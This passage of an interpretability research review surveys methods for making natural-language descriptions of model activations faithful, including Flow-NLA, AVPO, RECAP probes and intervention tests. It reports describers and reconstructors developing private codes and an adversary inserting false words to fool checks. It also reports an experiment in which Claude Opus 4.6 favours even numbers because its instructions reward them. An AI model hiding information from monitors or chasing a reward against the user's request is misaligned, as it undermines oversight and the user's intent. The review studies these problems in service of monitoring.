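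Private codes can also develop, at least in small artificial settings. Dingeto trained NLAs on template stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. An independently trained reconstructor given the same descriptions depended less on the coded wording (8–23%, compared with 53–89% for the original) but still depended on true claims.

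Denamganaï looked for such codes in two released NLAs and found signs of one for Gemma but not for Qwen. Both NLAs had a more basic problem. A language model wrote a true account of each of about 95 conversations and then several false rivals, each with one or two details changed. A judge had to use the NLA's description to find the true account. The score corrects for what the judge could achieve with shuffled evidence:

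gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (1 − score with shuffled evidence)

The judge's gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when the judge had the conversation itself. Readers of Qwen's descriptions did much better when they only had to identify which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58–74%. We would expect these results if the descriptions identify activations well but are unreliable about details.

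The lineups test facts that anyone could check in the conversation. Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe could find this in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Rewarding more than the average

One proposed repair is to change what reconstruction rewards. Lek and colleagues point out that an ordinary reconstructor has to give a single answer. If several activations fit a description *z*, its best answer points towards their average *μ*(*z*), and the smallest possible error is

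error = 2 − 2 ‖*μ*(*z*)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of these, but the remaining two still average to zero. The expected reconstruction error is the same with or without the description, so the describer gets no credit for useful information.

Flow-NLA gives its reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is near (0.55, 0.5), then (0, 1) is almost as good a guess as (1, 0). The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so it now earns a reward. Averaging over many noise levels rewards information that a single best guess would miss.

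Lek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same three models:

| Target model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Accuracy on questions about the text changed by less than a point. These are substantial improvements, but most claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase in confabulation that ordinary training causes. It also doesn't solve the codebook problem, because a reconstructor that has learned the code could remove the noise just as well.

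### Rewarding accurate text

A more direct approach is to have a judge reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained normally for 500 rounds, then used this reward for the last 50, and the accuracy of claims about the text improved substantially. When they applied the reward throughout training, the describer learned to be vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA invented a student organisation at the wrong university, while the NLA with the constant reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a probable university setting. The vaguer description is less likely to be wrong but also less informative, and an accuracy score alone doesn't measure that loss.

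*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a describer to rebuild the source text. A separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text without seeing the activation. If an answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the mistake was already in the rebuilt text. The training method, AVPO, samples eight versions of each text and uses direct preference optimisation to favour the better ones. The reward measures how well a version preserves the gist, the details, and the names and numbers.

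For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best previous method scored 45.4% on questions about gist and 53.1% on questions about details. AVPO scored up to 17.1 and 9.3 points higher. The comparison didn't include an NLA, and the same Qwen model provided the training rewards and graded the answers, which may have favoured AVPO. Outputs also became more repetitive. When Llama described its own activations, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% before preference training to 28.4% after four rounds.

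AVPO makes text inversion the explicit goal. This is useful when the source text is unavailable, but a reader who already has the text learns little from a perfect copy. The reward also discourages the describer from mentioning a conclusion that the target model has reached but not written, so the method is better suited to reducing invented details than to finding privileged information.

### Training the target model to be readable

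Dingeto's approach changes the target model instead of the describer. His method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors that have to read chosen facts from the model's activations during training. The model learns to minimise

total loss = language-model loss + *w* × prediction loss

where *w* sets the importance of keeping those facts readable. The predictors compare their answers with known facts, so a private code between a describer and a reconstructor can't satisfy them.

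In the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on the modified models stated the chosen facts correctly almost 100% of the time, and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. New probes could detect 64 chosen words almost perfectly, scoring 0.97–0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.77–0.80 without the training. But only 44–46% of the words the describer stated were correct, though this was far better than the 6% for the unmodified model. So an activation can contain readable information and still be described inaccurately.

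Dingeto therefore recommends using the probe to check the describer. With RECAP, the probe scored 0.965 at ranking true claims above false ones, compared with 0.823 without it. When an adversary inserted false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe scored 0.952 with RECAP and 0.508, close to guessing, without it.

The protection covers only facts that researchers chose in advance, and adding it to a model requires further training. A readable fact may also have little to do with the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activations that contained the chosen facts, the output barely changed. A description of those facts could therefore be true of the activation without describing its effect on the output.

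### Testing what the description predicts

Šekrst and Geld suggest using interventions to check claims about a state's effects. Researchers would separate the part of a description that identifies the state from the part about its effects, edit the second part, and rebuild a vector from both the original and edited descriptions. If the vectors are the same, the reconstruction score provides no support for the claim. If they differ, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as claimed.

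Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already run a similar test. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two versions. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. They interpret this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward.

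Šekrst and Geld point out that the new vector may simply act like an added instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The experiment would then show that the edited words can influence the model, but not that the original description was right about why the model chose an even number. A stronger test would also remove the state that the description identifies, without adding new content, and check whether the preference for even numbers disappears.
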